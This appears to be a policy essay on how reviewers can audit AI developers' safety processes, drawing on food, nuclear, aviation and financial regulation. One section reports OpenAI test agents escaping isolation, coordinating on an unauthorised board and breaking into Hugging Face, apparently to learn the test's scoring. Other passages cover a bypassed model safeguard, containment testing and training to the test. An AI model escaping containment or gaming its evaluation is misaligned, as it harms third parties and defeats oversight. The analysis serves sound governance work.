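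An AI developer has an incentive to weaken a test that might delay a profitable release. It could choose an easy test, give the model a small computing budget or stop after a few attempts. Reviewers should therefore ask which tests the developer considered and rejected, and why. They will often need help from the developer's staff, because a company knows more about its hazards than outside reviewers do and can use that knowledge to hide them.

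Requiring companies to plan can help even if they don't have to carry out the plans. Massachusetts has such a law for companies that use large amounts of toxic chemicals, which must plan how they could use less. In one survey, about 80% of facilities said they had carried out at least some of the projects they identified. Statewide use of these chemicals fell by 41% between 1990 and 1999, and emissions fell by 87%. However, many other New England states without a comparable law also cut emissions by more than the national average, so the law may account for only part of these reductions.

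### When planning becomes paperwork

The early results of the American food rules were discouraging. The Food and Drug Administration could inspect fish processors only once a year, and it looked at one product line per visit. The chosen line wasn't running in about half of these visits, so inspectors could check only the paperwork. Three years after the rules took effect, most fish processors still had plans that did not comply.

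Meat and poultry plants had government inspectors on site all the time. Yet when the Department of Agriculture reviewed 47 plants in depth in 2000 and 2001, it found significant violations in 44, and 42 of those had incomplete hazard analyses. The regular inspectors could tell whether workers followed the plant's safety plan, but most lacked the expertise to judge whether the plan was adequate.

Food still seems to have become safer. The department found *Salmonella* between 10% and 60% less often than before, depending on the product, and illnesses from seven major kinds of bacteria fell by 23% between 1996 and 2001. Coglianese and Lazer caution that these comparisons don't rule out other causes. In *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, Coglianese and Nash say they think similar methods can help protect the environment, but are unlikely to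 be reliable enough to be society's main way of doing so.

When food regulators approve poor plans, people get sick, and health officials can count the cases. AI reviewers mostly lack this feedback, so a developer's poor precautions against an engineered epidemic could go unnoticed for years.

### Leashes for AI

Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, apply the theory to AI. They argue that AI has too many uses, and changes too quickly, for regulators to write fixed rules for all of it. For example, a ban on racial data might not stop a model from discriminating, because the model could learn similar patterns from postal codes. They would instead require companies to document what their systems are for, look for possible failures, test for them and keep monitoring the systems after release. They would still use fixed rules for narrow problems, such as requiring a car's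 AI-assisted brakes to pass the same test as any other brakes.

Coglianese and Crum give the example of a self-driving test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car's software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the crash but could not work out what she was, and the backup driver was allegedly watching television on her phone. Coglianese and Crum suggest that an outside review of the company's safety plan might have led to more testing at night. Nobody can know whether that would have saved her, but a reviewer could have noticed the lack of night-time tests without deciding how many deaths per million miles are tolerable.

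Coglianese and Crum accept that companies may merely "go through the motions", and say that regulators or other outsiders will need to audit them. But Coglianese and Lazer point out that private auditors have a reason to please the companies that pay them. They add that the conditions that make outcomes hard to measure also tend to make good management hard to define.

Management-based regulation is also difficult to apply because it should be stricter where the potential harm is greater. Coglianese and Crum propose asking what is the worst that could happen. That is easy to answer for a system that recommends films, but experts disagree about the most capable models. Regulators therefore still need some judgment of how dangerous a system is, if only to decide which companies must plan and how thoroughly. The computing-power thresholds in existing laws may be enough for that.

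### Six subjects for a process review

A team that visits an AI developer could examine at least six subjects without using a shared capability threshold:

| Subject | Evidence | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard identification | Successive versions of the risk list, misuse scenarios, concerns raised by staff | An employee reported a plausible hazard and nobody assessed it |
| Tests before release | Dated test plans, raw results, the exact model version, the release decision | The company released a model before the tests were complete, or tested a different version |
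| Independence of safety decisions | Reporting lines, bonus rules, records of objections | A manager responsible for the launch date overruled the safety team without giving a reason |
| Containment | Access logs, network settings, staff attempts to break out | A supposedly isolated system could reach the internet |
| Incident reporting | Internal alerts, the time of each response, interviews | Staff knew of a serious incident but did not tell the authorities in time |
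| Following the company's own framework | The version in force on the day, exceptions, minutes of meetings | The company skipped a promised step, or changed a threshold after seeing a result |

Hazard identification is probably the hardest part to judge. Ziosi and colleagues report that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems, and that methods for listing them are immature. A reviewer can confirm that the company searched for hazards, but not that it found them all. As a partial check, outside experts could write their own list before they see the company's. If they name ten plausible hazards and the company has never considered four of them, its search was too narrow.

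Incident reporting depends on records that the company has to create before anything goes wrong. The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) makes this point in its safety chapter, drafted by expert groups whose chairs included Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake. Information about an incident is often scattered, and the company may lose or overwrite it before anyone notices a problem. A reviewer could therefore pick an ordinary week and ask the company to reconstruct what one of its AI agents did. If the company can't, it probably couldn't investigate an accident either.

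Documents and managers may both make a developer's safety process look better than it is, so reviewers also need to hear from other staff. Bommasani and colleagues recommend protecting whistleblowers, along with outside evaluations and a system for reporting harm after release, as part of a policy they call "trust but verify".

Reviewers should also choose which decisions to examine. Suppose a company skips a required step in one release out of five. A reviewer who examines five randomly chosen releases has a 67% chance of finding at least one violation. Examining ten raises the chance to 89%. If the company picks the releases, the reviewer may find no violations.

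### Who decides what is acceptable in Europe and California

The EU Code requires a great deal of process but does not set a common level of acceptable risk. Each developer that signs it must set its own criteria for accepting a risk, including a series of risk tiers, and describe and justify them in a written framework. In the framework, the developer must also outline the safeguards each tier would require, estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached so far, and explain whether governments or other outsiders have any influence on the decision to proceed.

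Before a release, the developer identifies the risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. According to the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, signatories also promise to base their decisions about development, release and use on the result.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that under the Code developers may choose how much risk they accept but must define measurable tiers in advance, based on what models can do. This stops a developer from loosening its criteria just before a release, but not from choosing loose ones at the start. One company might accept a 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe each year and another only 1 in 10,000. Both would have to justify their choice, and a reviewer could reject a poor argument from either, but the Code sets no limit that would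 let the reviewer reject a careful argument for 1 in 100.

The timetable also leaves outsiders little time to challenge a developer's framework. The developer must confirm the framework at least two weeks before release and give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming it. If the developer takes all the time allowed, the office receives the framework about a week before the model comes out.

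Under the Code, developers must reassess their frameworks at least once a year, or sooner if, for example, a serious incident casts doubt on them. The assessment covers adherence, meaning whether the company did what it promised, and adequacy, meaning whether those promises suit the risks of its models now and over the next 12 months. A reviewer can judge adherence from dated records. Adequacy depends partly on how much risk is acceptable after the company has kept every promise, and the Code lets the company decide that. Following the Code does not conclusively prove that a developer has complied with the AI Act.

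California's SB 53 mostly holds large developers to their own rules. It requires them to publish a framework that covers the models they use internally as well as those they release. The state can seek penalties if they fail to publish it, fail to report a serious incident or break their own rules. The law defines catastrophic risk but sets no limit on how likely a catastrophe may be. A developer with lax thresholds can therefore comply fully, while one with strict thresholds risks a fine whenever it falls short of them.

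### Scoring twelve frameworks

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues scored twelve developers' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from practices in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. For each criterion in each framework, they published a quotation, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

Anthropic had the highest score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best practice found at any of the twelve on every criterion:

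| Part of the framework | Median | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Safeguards and other responses to risk | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Governance has the largest gap between the typical company and the best practices. One possible reason is that companies can copy governance from older industries, while methods of analysing AI risk are still new. This is encouraging for process review, because a company can appoint a risk officer or an internal auditor without a theory of how AI could cause a catastrophe. However, the median score for committing to have a senior executive dedicated to risk was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero for committing to internal audit.

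These percentages measure the commitments in companies' documents, not safety, and a company might take more or less care than it promises. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the documents may not reflect what a company does, that they scored the presence of commitments and not their quality, and that scoring involves subjective judgement.

The criteria also include judgements about how cautious a company should be, though many people would agree with them. Under the standard the criteria use, a company should state the maximum risk it will accept as a probability and a severity, leave a safety margin, and commit to pausing if it cannot put adequate controls in place. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining their risk tolerance. A company that openly accepted a 1 in 10 annual chance of catastrophe could, in principle, score higher on that criterion than a very cautious company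 that refused to give a number.

The weight given to each category can also change how developers rank. If one developer scores 60% on governance and 10% on risk analysis, and another scores 20% and 40%, the first leads by 35% to 30% with equal weights. If risk analysis counts double, the second leads by 33% to 27%. Choosing the weights therefore means deciding whether good management can make up for a poor understanding of the danger.

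The detailed findings are more useful to a reviewer than the ranking, because people can check a finding such as "This company has no internal auditor" and the company can act on it, even if they disagree with the ranking's weights.

### Two developers that both follow their rules

A process review would miss differences between developers' hazard limits. Suppose two developers test similar models on the same biological task, and novices succeed 2% of the time without AI and 6% of the time with either model. One developer requires stronger safeguards if a model at least doubles the success rate, the other only if it multiplies the rate by at least five. Both models triple the rate, so the first developer delays its release and the second goes ahead.

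Both companies fixed their thresholds in advance, tested the right version, let an independent team check the results and did what their frameworks required. A review of adherence would find no fault with either. If the stricter company had finished its tests a week late, it would have received the worse report, even though only that company held back its model.

Reviewers can also check the reasons for each threshold. Suppose the more permissive company says that a fivefold increase is acceptable because its monitoring stops 95% of dangerous requests. If its own trials show that the monitoring stops only 70%, then 30% get through instead of 5%, six times as many as the company assumed. Reviewers can report that the threshold rests on a false claim without deciding how much risk is tolerable.

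But the trials might confirm the 95%, and the company's directors might say that they understand the remaining danger and accept it for the sake of medical research. Reviewers would then have no further process failure to report. They could show a government how the two companies differ, but they couldn't call the more permissive company's threshold wrong unless somebody had decided how much risk that company may impose on others.

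### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking abilities, AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought their main aim was to understand how the test's scoring worked.

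The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to its technical report on the incident, OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack.

Several of these failures were unrelated to the agents' capabilities. The isolation did not work, because agents could talk to one another and reach an outside company. The messages built up and nobody stopped them. The victim announced the attack four days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own test. Reviewers could call all of this unacceptable without agreeing on a cyber threshold, since no developer claims that its tests are allowed to break into other companies.

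Reviewers examining the developer's process before July could have looked for the same weaknesses. An engineer could have tried to pass a file between two supposedly isolated agents, or to contact an outside server from inside the test. Reviewers could also have asked who read the agents' messages, how soon, and who had the authority to stop the test at night. They might still have missed the route the agents later found, because 1,200 agents can try far more things than a visiting engineer. But if nobody had tried to defeat the developer's plan, the reviewers could have reported that as a finding.

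Reviewers could also have asked whether the company's list of hazards included harm during testing. Much of the planning for dangerous AI concerns what customers might do after release. The EU Code requires a full risk assessment before a model goes on the market but allows lighter checks during development. In this case the harm occurred during testing, without any malicious customer.

A capability threshold might still have made the test safer from the start, if it had committed OpenAI to much stronger isolation for any model that could break into a real company. Someone also had to decide whether to run so many capable agents at once, and how reliable the isolation had to be before doing so. Reviewers can't settle those questions by inspecting the network, because perfect isolation may be impossible and banning such tests would leave the company knowing less about its own models.

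### Having rules and getting results

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets standards against money laundering and arranges for countries to review one another. Each country receives separate ratings for technical compliance and effectiveness, so that good procedures don't conceal poor results. Technical compliance covers whether the country has the laws and institutions that the FATF's 40 recommendations call for. Effectiveness covers whether those laws and institutions achieve 11 intended outcomes, such as keeping criminals from hiding behind companies.

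Having adequate rules can differ greatly from getting results. In its 2022 report on the state of effectiveness and compliance, the FATF said that 76% of countries had satisfactorily implemented its recommendations, up from 36% in 2012, but that results lagged behind. About 52% of countries had adequate laws and structures for finding out who really owns a company, but only 9% were effective at it.

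Timing may explain some of the gap. A country can earn a better technical rating soon after it passes a law, but it usually has to wait for its next full assessment to get a new effectiveness rating. The two scales may also not be equally demanding. Even so, the gap between 52% and 9% is a strong reason not to treat a written procedure as proof that it works.

AI reviewers could separate their findings in the same way. A company may have an excellent written rule that staff must monitor for dangerous requests. To test the rule, reviewers could submit 200 disguised requests and count how many the company catches. If it catches 130, its monitoring works 65% of the time on requests of that kind. Reviewers can collect this evidence about results without a common danger threshold. Similarly, the FATF's assessors don't know how much money criminals launder, so they judge evidence such as investigations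 and confiscated assets against the risks each country faces.

In aviation, too, the same score can reflect different problems. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, audits how well governments oversee aviation safety. Its auditors work through standard questions on subjects such as pilot licensing, aircraft certification and accident investigation, then calculate the percentage of relevant questions with satisfactory answers. Two countries could both score 75% even though one has outdated manuals and the other has too few qualified inspectors. The agency therefore has a separate category, the "significant safety concern", for failures that pose an immediate risk to flights.

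These auditors can identify such a failure without calculating the chance of a crash, but they have detailed international standards that define a safe airline or a qualified pilot. AI reviewers would first have to write many of the equivalent standards. Until they do, they could at least report an urgent failure separately, so that a good average doesn't hide it.

### Findings that need a view of tolerable risk

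Evidence about process can establish many facts about a company, but often a further question remains that only a view of tolerable risk can answer:

| What reviewers can find from process | What needs a view of tolerable risk |
|---|---|
| The company skipped a test it had promised | Whether the promised test was demanding enough |
| The company changed its threshold after seeing the result | Where the threshold should have been |
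| Monitoring caught 65% of the reviewers' dangerous requests | Whether 65% is enough for a public release |
| Nobody assessed a hazard that an employee had reported | Whether the hazard is serious enough to stop a release |
| An isolated agent could reach the internet | How often isolation may fail |

The findings on the left would justify a recommendation, in some cases an urgent one. A company that tests a different model from the one it releases has no good defence, whatever its view of AI risk. Reviewers who disagree about how likely a catastrophe is could still sign the same report on such a company.

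Without agreed hazard limits, reviewers could not sign a statement that the company is safe enough. Suppose a developer improves its isolation until it fails in only 1 run out of 10,000. The engineers have tested it, an independent team has checked the results, and everyone has followed the framework. If the company runs a million tests a year, it can still expect about 100 escapes. Whether that is tolerable depends on what the escaped agents could do and on who has agreed to bear the risk.

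## How reviews and yardsticks can develop together

If a developer reported 100 escapes in a million test runs and its competitors counted escapes in the same way, reviewers would have the beginnings of a common yardstick, even before anyone decided how many escapes to tolerate. Nuclear safety developed partly in this order. The IAEA set up its programme of plant visits six years before an international group proposed targets for reactor accidents. But the visits did not lead governments to adopt a single target, so starting with reviews does not guarantee agreement.

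### What came first in nuclear safety

In 1934, eight years before the first reactor ran, the forerunner of the ICRP recommended that workers receive no more than 0.2 roentgens of X-rays a day. That is about 2 mSv a day, or 500 mSv over a working year of 250 days, which is 25 times the average yearly limit the ICRP recommends now.

The first rules for reactors were cruder. Proske, in *Safety Targets for Probabilistic Safety Analysis for Swiss Nuclear Power Plants*, gives a formula that an American committee used in the 1950s for siting reactors without a containment building:

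Distance in km = 0.016 × √(thermal power in kilowatts)

Under the formula, a reactor with a thermal power of 1 million kilowatts would need an exclusion radius of 16 km. The formula didn't require an estimate of how often accidents happen, and such estimates were very uncertain. A 1957 American study put the yearly chance of reactor damage between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000.

| Year | Measures and standards | International reviews |
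|---|---|---|
| 1934 | Daily X-ray limit for workers | |
| 1974 | IAEA begins a programme of safety standards for power plants | |
| 1975 | US Reactor Safety Study, the first large probabilistic safety assessment | |
| 1982 | US regulator publishes draft safety goals | IAEA begins the OSART programme |
| 1986 | US regulator adopts its safety goals | |
| 1988 | International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group proposes accident targets | |
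| 1994 | | Governments adopt the Convention on Nuclear Safety, without accident targets |

Nuclear reviewers were able to begin work without an agreed accident frequency, but they had dose limits, a method for estimating accident frequencies, a growing set of written standards and a shared understanding of how a reactor works. An AI review that began tomorrow would have much less to start from, and the nuclear timeline does not show how well a review works without that shared knowledge.

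The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island gave the IAEA a reason to send out review teams and the American regulator a reason to define an acceptable risk. Each might have happened without the other, so the dates also don't show that reviews led to the targets.

Switzerland offers a clearer case of measurement leading to a rule. Proske describes a full 1983 assessment of the Beznau plant, which calculated a high core damage frequency. The improvements that followed included strengthening cable trays, electrical cabinets and masonry walls against earthquakes and adding another direct-current power supply. Engineers at Beznau could see that the walls were weak before today's thresholds for core damage frequency became law. In 1987 the regulator required assessments from all the country's plants. Swiss rules now require immediate measures when the frequency is above 1 in 10,000 a year, and measures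 "if appropriate" when it is above 1 in 100,000.

### Checking a target against experience

The 1988 targets for existing plants were a yearly chance of no more than 1 in 10,000 for core damage and 1 in 100,000 for accidents that require protective measures outside the plant. Future plants were to do at least ten times better. In a later report, the IAEA's *The Safety of Nuclear Power* (1992), the advisory group compared the targets for existing plants with operating experience. It counted one severe accident, Three Mile Island, in about 5,000 reactor-years at water reactors of the types it was considering, and left out Chernobyl because it was a different design.

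The group called this record not quite as good as the target but acceptably close. However, one accident is weak evidence either way. Plants that exactly met the target would have at least one accident in 5,000 reactor-years about 39% of the time. Plants with ten times the target accident rate would have one or none about 4% of the time, so the record is some evidence against a rate that high.

The off-site target was even harder to check. The group said no such plant had ever needed protective measures outside its fence, but admitted the record was too short to prove much. Plants ten times worse than the target would have had about a 61% chance of the same clean record. The claim also depends on what counts as "needed", because in 1979 the governor of Pennsylvania advised pregnant women and young children near Three Mile Island to leave.

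By 2011, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *The Structure and Application of High Level Safety Goals* (2011), most countries applied a core damage limit of about 1 in 100,000 to new reactors of the most common type. The advisory group had asked for the same limit for future plants 23 years earlier. Countries adopted similar values without a treaty requiring them, though regulators still define large releases differently.

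### How European regulators closed the gaps

European regulators went further with written requirements than anyone had with accident frequencies. In 1999 the heads of several national authorities founded the Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association (WENRA). One of its early tasks was to give the European Union an independent view of reactor safety in countries that wanted to join. The members then turned to their own differences, and in 2006 they published "reference levels" for existing reactors. There were soon nearly 300 in 18 areas, drawn largely from IAEA standards.

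A reference level is a requirement detailed enough for a regulator to say whether a country meets it. One, for instance, calls for a full safety review of each plant at least every ten years. Members compared their countries with every level twice, first looking at the national rules and then at what the plants actually did. They used three grades:

- A: the country already matches the reference level.
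- B: it differs, but can justify the difference on safety grounds.
- C: it differs and should change.

A country whose operators review their plants every ten years out of habit, without a rule requiring it, would get an A for its plants and a C for its rules. Its regulator would have to write the missing rule. If the law required the reviews but operators kept postponing them, the country would get a better grade for its rules than for its plants.

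Regulators discussed one another's assessments, so a country could not simply give itself a high rating. Each member drew up a plan to close its gaps by a shared target date of 2010. Members finished most of the work around then, though some took longer.

The members did all this without a common limit on core damage frequency, which they left each country to set. They agreed that operators must carry out a probabilistic safety assessment and keep it up to date. After Fukushima they revised the levels and added a section on natural hazards, which says plants should be designed for earthquakes, floods and similar events at least as rare as 1 in 10,000 a year. The regulators had worked together for more than a decade by then, and they chose this number to address a weakness that the accident had exposed.

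Several things made this easier than it would be for AI. WENRA's members were regulators, so the people who found a gap could usually do something about it. They had a reason to hurry, because the European Commission had proposed binding nuclear safety rules in 2003. The grades also record only whether rules and practices match the reference levels, not how much safer anyone became.

The nearest AI equivalent is a comparison of company policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that twenty companies had agreed to publish such policies by December 2025, and twelve had done so. It sets out what the policies have in common and the relevant parts of the EU code and California's law. But a company can't learn from a list of common elements which of its differences it should remove, or by when.

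An AI reference level might read: "Before each major test, people who did not build the isolated environment try to get an agent out of it." A company that does this regularly but has never promised to would get an A for practice and a C for policy. It could also argue for a B, perhaps because its agents run on machines with no network connection. Reviewers would then have to decide whether that reason is good enough, and publishing their decision would help the next team.

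### What AI reviews could leave behind

Those published answers could gradually become a standard. Suppose a developer claims that a model can't complete a certain attack because it failed in all ten attempts. Reviewers reject the claim because ten failures are weak evidence for it. A second developer makes the same claim about its own model after thirty failed attempts, and the reviewers accept it for a low-risk release. After a dozen such decisions, developers would have a fair idea of how much evidence they need. Somebody could then write a minimum number of attempts into a common protocol and cite those decisions to justify it.

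Reviews and yardsticks can develop together only if reviewers give their reasons in public. A confidential report may help the company that receives it, but nobody else can learn from it or object to it. Reviewers could leave out the details of an attack and still say, for example, that ten attempts were too few.

Results from repeated tests would accumulate in a similar way. A model that completes a practice network in 3 of 10 attempts could plausibly have a true success rate from 7% to 65%. If six institutes each ran ten attempts on the same version under the same protocol, and the model succeeded 18 times in total, the range would shrink to between about 19% and 43%. To combine their results, the institutes would first have to agree on the budget, the harness and the marking, but not on what success rate is dangerous.

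Incident records need a common form too, and they need to include the number of tests run. If one company has four escapes in 2 million tests and another has three in 300,000, their counts are similar but their rates are 2 and 10 per million. A useful record would also give the model version, the safeguards in place, how long the problem lasted, and whether the company or an outsider noticed it.

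Companies will be reluctant to hand over such records if the government can use them as evidence for a fine. Australia now faces this problem. After OpenAI agents got into an Australian government health website that included a Medicare statistics portal, the government published a review in November 2026. As Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) explains, the review recommended exploring protections for people who report incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities. The government announced a plan for new AI laws the same day, but did not say in it how it would limit the use of what companies disclose.

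### Grading incidents by severity

The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale, or INES, is an example of a common record of accidents. The IAEA and the OECD's nuclear agency introduced it in 1990 so that officials could explain events to the public in consistent terms. It runs from 1 to 7, with each level roughly ten times as severe as the one below. Levels 1 to 3 are incidents and levels 4 to 7 are accidents. Chernobyl and Fukushima are rated level 7, and Three Mile Island is rated level 5.

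Officials separately rate the radiation that reached people and the environment, the damage to barriers inside the plant, and how far the plant's layers of protection failed, even if nothing escaped. The event takes the highest of the three ratings, so officials don't have to combine unlike measures, such as a worker's dose and a broken valve, into one score.

An AI scale could borrow this last idea, because AI incidents also involve harms that are hard to add together, such as deaths, stolen money and leaked records. It could also borrow the third test. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the immediate harm was small compared with a major disaster, but the isolation failed and many agents cooperated without permission. A scale based only on harm would rank this incident well below a large ordinary fraud, while reviewers concerned about loss of control would probably rank it much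 higher.

Existing schemes mostly sort AI incidents by harm or by urgency. In 2024 the OECD distinguished hazards, which could lead to harm, from incidents, serious incidents and disasters. The EU's code of practice sets deadlines for a developer's first report on a serious incident: 2 days if it seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for serious harm to health, among other things. These deadlines reflect how soon officials need to hear about an incident, not how bad it is, so a power cut must be reported sooner than a death even though it is not worse.

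These categories are less precise than the nuclear ones. For the higher INES levels, officials can compare a release with a quantity in terabecquerels. To rate a failure of protections, they can count the safety systems still available, which the plant's design documents list. Proske notes that Swiss officials also use the calculated chance of core damage during the event. An AI company may have no agreed list of safeguards to count, and two safeguards may fail together if the same model both does the work and monitors it.

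The nuclear scale has its own weaknesses. Each country rates its own events, and early ratings can be badly wrong. Japan first rated the Fukushima accident at level 4, then raised it to 5, and then to 7 a month after the tsunami. The scale's manual also advises against using it to compare safety between countries, partly because countries differ in how they report minor events. Nor does a high rating require anyone to close a plant. INES has a quantity, a method and a set of values, but by design it leaves the response to others.

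For AI, a rough scale with separate grades for harm and for failed protections might be enough at first. Reviewers would learn a good deal by having several national teams rate the same twenty past incidents and comparing the results. If the teams agreed about most of the frauds but disagreed about the escapes, the definition of an escape would need more work.

### The common standards proposed in 2026

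In June 2026 the American government acted against two AI models without any such scale. Amazon researchers had got around a safeguard on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and the model had identified software vulnerabilities and in one case written code to exploit them. The commerce secretary placed Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls, so Anthropic had to disable both worldwide. Anthropic said less capable rival models could do the same. According to the South African technology site TechCentral, access returned two weeks later after a negotiation that Anthropic said had no rules, protocol or playbook.

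A month later Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body that would test new models for cyber, biological and deception risks. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, passing them could become a condition of sale in the United States. The plan would start with review and try to turn the results into a binding yardstick.

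By September, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were working on a standards body of their own, as OpenAI confirmed in The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) says it would write practical benchmarks for the three companies' existing safety commitments. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026) cites a report by The Information that the body would also set rules for reporting incidents, accredit auditors and decide which models need assessment. The companies had not decided whether the body would run tests itself.

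On 21 September, 22 political leaders made a broader proposal, asking United Nations members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Their statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), specifies no threshold and no way to measure one. It is not binding, and the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign it (Hindustan Times, 2026).

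The Paris call of 9 November is more specific about measurement. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that the call's signatories promised a common framework for evaluating and managing risk, building on the work of NAAIMES. They also agreed to publish non-sensitive results in standard formats and collect them in a public repository. The evaluations would focus on cyberattacks, on nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical misuse, and on loss of control.

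A yardstick needs a quantity, a method, a value and a response, and each proposal supplies only some of these:

| Proposal | What to measure | How to measure it | Value that matters | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders' call, September | Capability, not defined further | Independent evaluation, no method given | None | States meet |
| Planned industry authority | Safety commitments, incidents, which models need assessment | Benchmarks still to be written | None published | Undecided |
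| Paris call, November | Misuse and loss of control | Common framework and standard formats, still to be written | None | Public results and early warnings |
| Australian plan, November | Serious risks and incidents | Independent evaluation | Undecided | "Significant penalties" for breaking the rules |

The Paris call would probably help comparison most, provided the common formats record how evaluators ran each test. A repository of scores alone could easily mislead people, as the mixed comparison of Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol did. If every entry gave the harness, the budget and the number of attempts, readers could at least tell which scores can be compared.

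Its membership is a weakness. The Canadian technology site BetaKit lists six countries and ten companies behind the text, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, but not Google, Meta, the United States or China. Britain and Japan took part in the meeting but are not among the six. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) adds that the French announcement included no timetable or sanctions, and that Japan's prime minister said countries could take different approaches to monitoring models.

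Google is helping to plan the industry authority but hasn't signed the Paris call. If the two efforts produced different formats, OpenAI and Anthropic might have to report the same test twice, and Google's results might still not be comparable with Mistral's. The industry authority could fix this fairly easily by adopting whatever format NAAIMES members agree on.

The harder problem left by the leaders' call is that someone has to announce that a model has crossed a threshold before states can be convened. A developer might dispute the test, and a government might prefer not to have its leading company named. Members of an institution could avoid some of this difficulty by agreeing in advance that any of them may request a meeting when two independent evaluators report the same result. Governments can settle that procedure now, while they continue to argue about which capabilities belong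 on the list.

### A common minimum that is too weak

A standard is easy to agree on if it requires nothing new. An authority that turns three companies' existing promises into benchmarks could usefully clarify those promises, but it would have little reason to include a hazard that all three have ignored. The companies also have an interest in where the benchmarks are set. Wallstreetcn, the site that published 李's account, reports worries that the authority could become a barrier to competitors, especially developers of open models, who are not expected to be in the first round of assessments.

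WENRA reduced this danger by starting from IAEA standards instead of its members' existing practices, so many members had to rewrite their rules. AI reviewers have no equivalent set of standards, but they could start from the strictest practice found at any developer and ask the others to justify their differences. The gap between Stelling and colleagues' combined score of 54% and the median of 18% suggests how much room for improvement that would leave.

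A minimum can also displace stricter requirements. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, some regulators use accident models only to add requirements, while others also remove a requirement if the model shows that it hardly affects risk. The second approach saves money and may be sensible for a well-understood pump. For AI, where the estimates are far weaker, a common threshold should probably only add duties, because an AI model that falls below it may still be dangerous in some way that nobody tested.

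Tom Wheeler, a former head of the American communications regulator, doubts that voluntary standards work. TechCentral quotes him as saying that voluntary compliance produces "only a suggestion, not a standard", and reports his view that bodies such as the FATF succeeded because countries faced consequences for ignoring them. He also warned that a process confined to companies would let governments appear to be acting. That warning is the best reason to think early review might delay a yardstick, since a minister who can point to a review programme has less need to win an argument about acceptable risk.

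The history of the Convention on Nuclear Safety partly supports him. The Convention left out the 1988 targets, although they were available, and its parties have not added them in more than thirty years of reports and meetings. WENRA made more progress because its members published the gaps and set a date for closing them. An AI review programme could do the same with little effort. Each report could list the judgements that reviewers couldn't make for lack of a common measure, and name who is supposed to supply that measure by the next visit.

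### Training to the test and outdated measures

If a model must pass a test before it can be sold, developers have a reason to prepare it for that test. Some of this preparation is harmless, and some is desirable, as when a company repairs a safeguard that an evaluator has broken. It becomes a problem when a model learns to refuse the particular requests in the test but still answers similar ones.

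Repeated submissions make this worse even if nobody cheats. Suppose a model that ought to fail has a 30% chance of passing by luck. If its developer may submit three slightly different versions, the chance that at least one passes is:

1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66%

Hassabis's voluntary 30-day review would need a rule about this. Evaluators could record every submission, including the failures, and use new tasks each time. They could also keep some tasks that no developer sees, and treat a much lower score on those tasks as a separate finding.

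Measures can also become outdated, though nuclear history shows that this isn't inevitable. The siting formula of the 1950s assumed a reactor without a containment building. Once engineers began putting reactors inside strong, leak-tight buildings, a rule based on power and distance no longer reflected the danger. As training methods improve, the computing-power thresholds in AI laws could become outdated in the same way.

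The ICRP lowered its recommended dose limit for workers to an average of 20 mSv a year in 1990, after new studies of atomic bomb survivors had raised the estimated risk of cancer. The core damage target for existing nuclear plants has changed much less, and several countries still use the 1980s figure of 1 in 10,000 a year. Regulators have had less reason to change it, because severe accidents are too rare to provide the kind of evidence that the ICRP got from survivors' medical records.

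AI measures are likely to need replacing far more often than either. A practice network that no model could complete in January may be too easy by December. Whoever adopts a test as a common trigger could give it an expiry date, perhaps a year ahead, so that developers don't go on passing a test that no longer measures anything important. They could also run the old and new tests on the same models before switching, so that reviewers can still compare this year's models with last year's.
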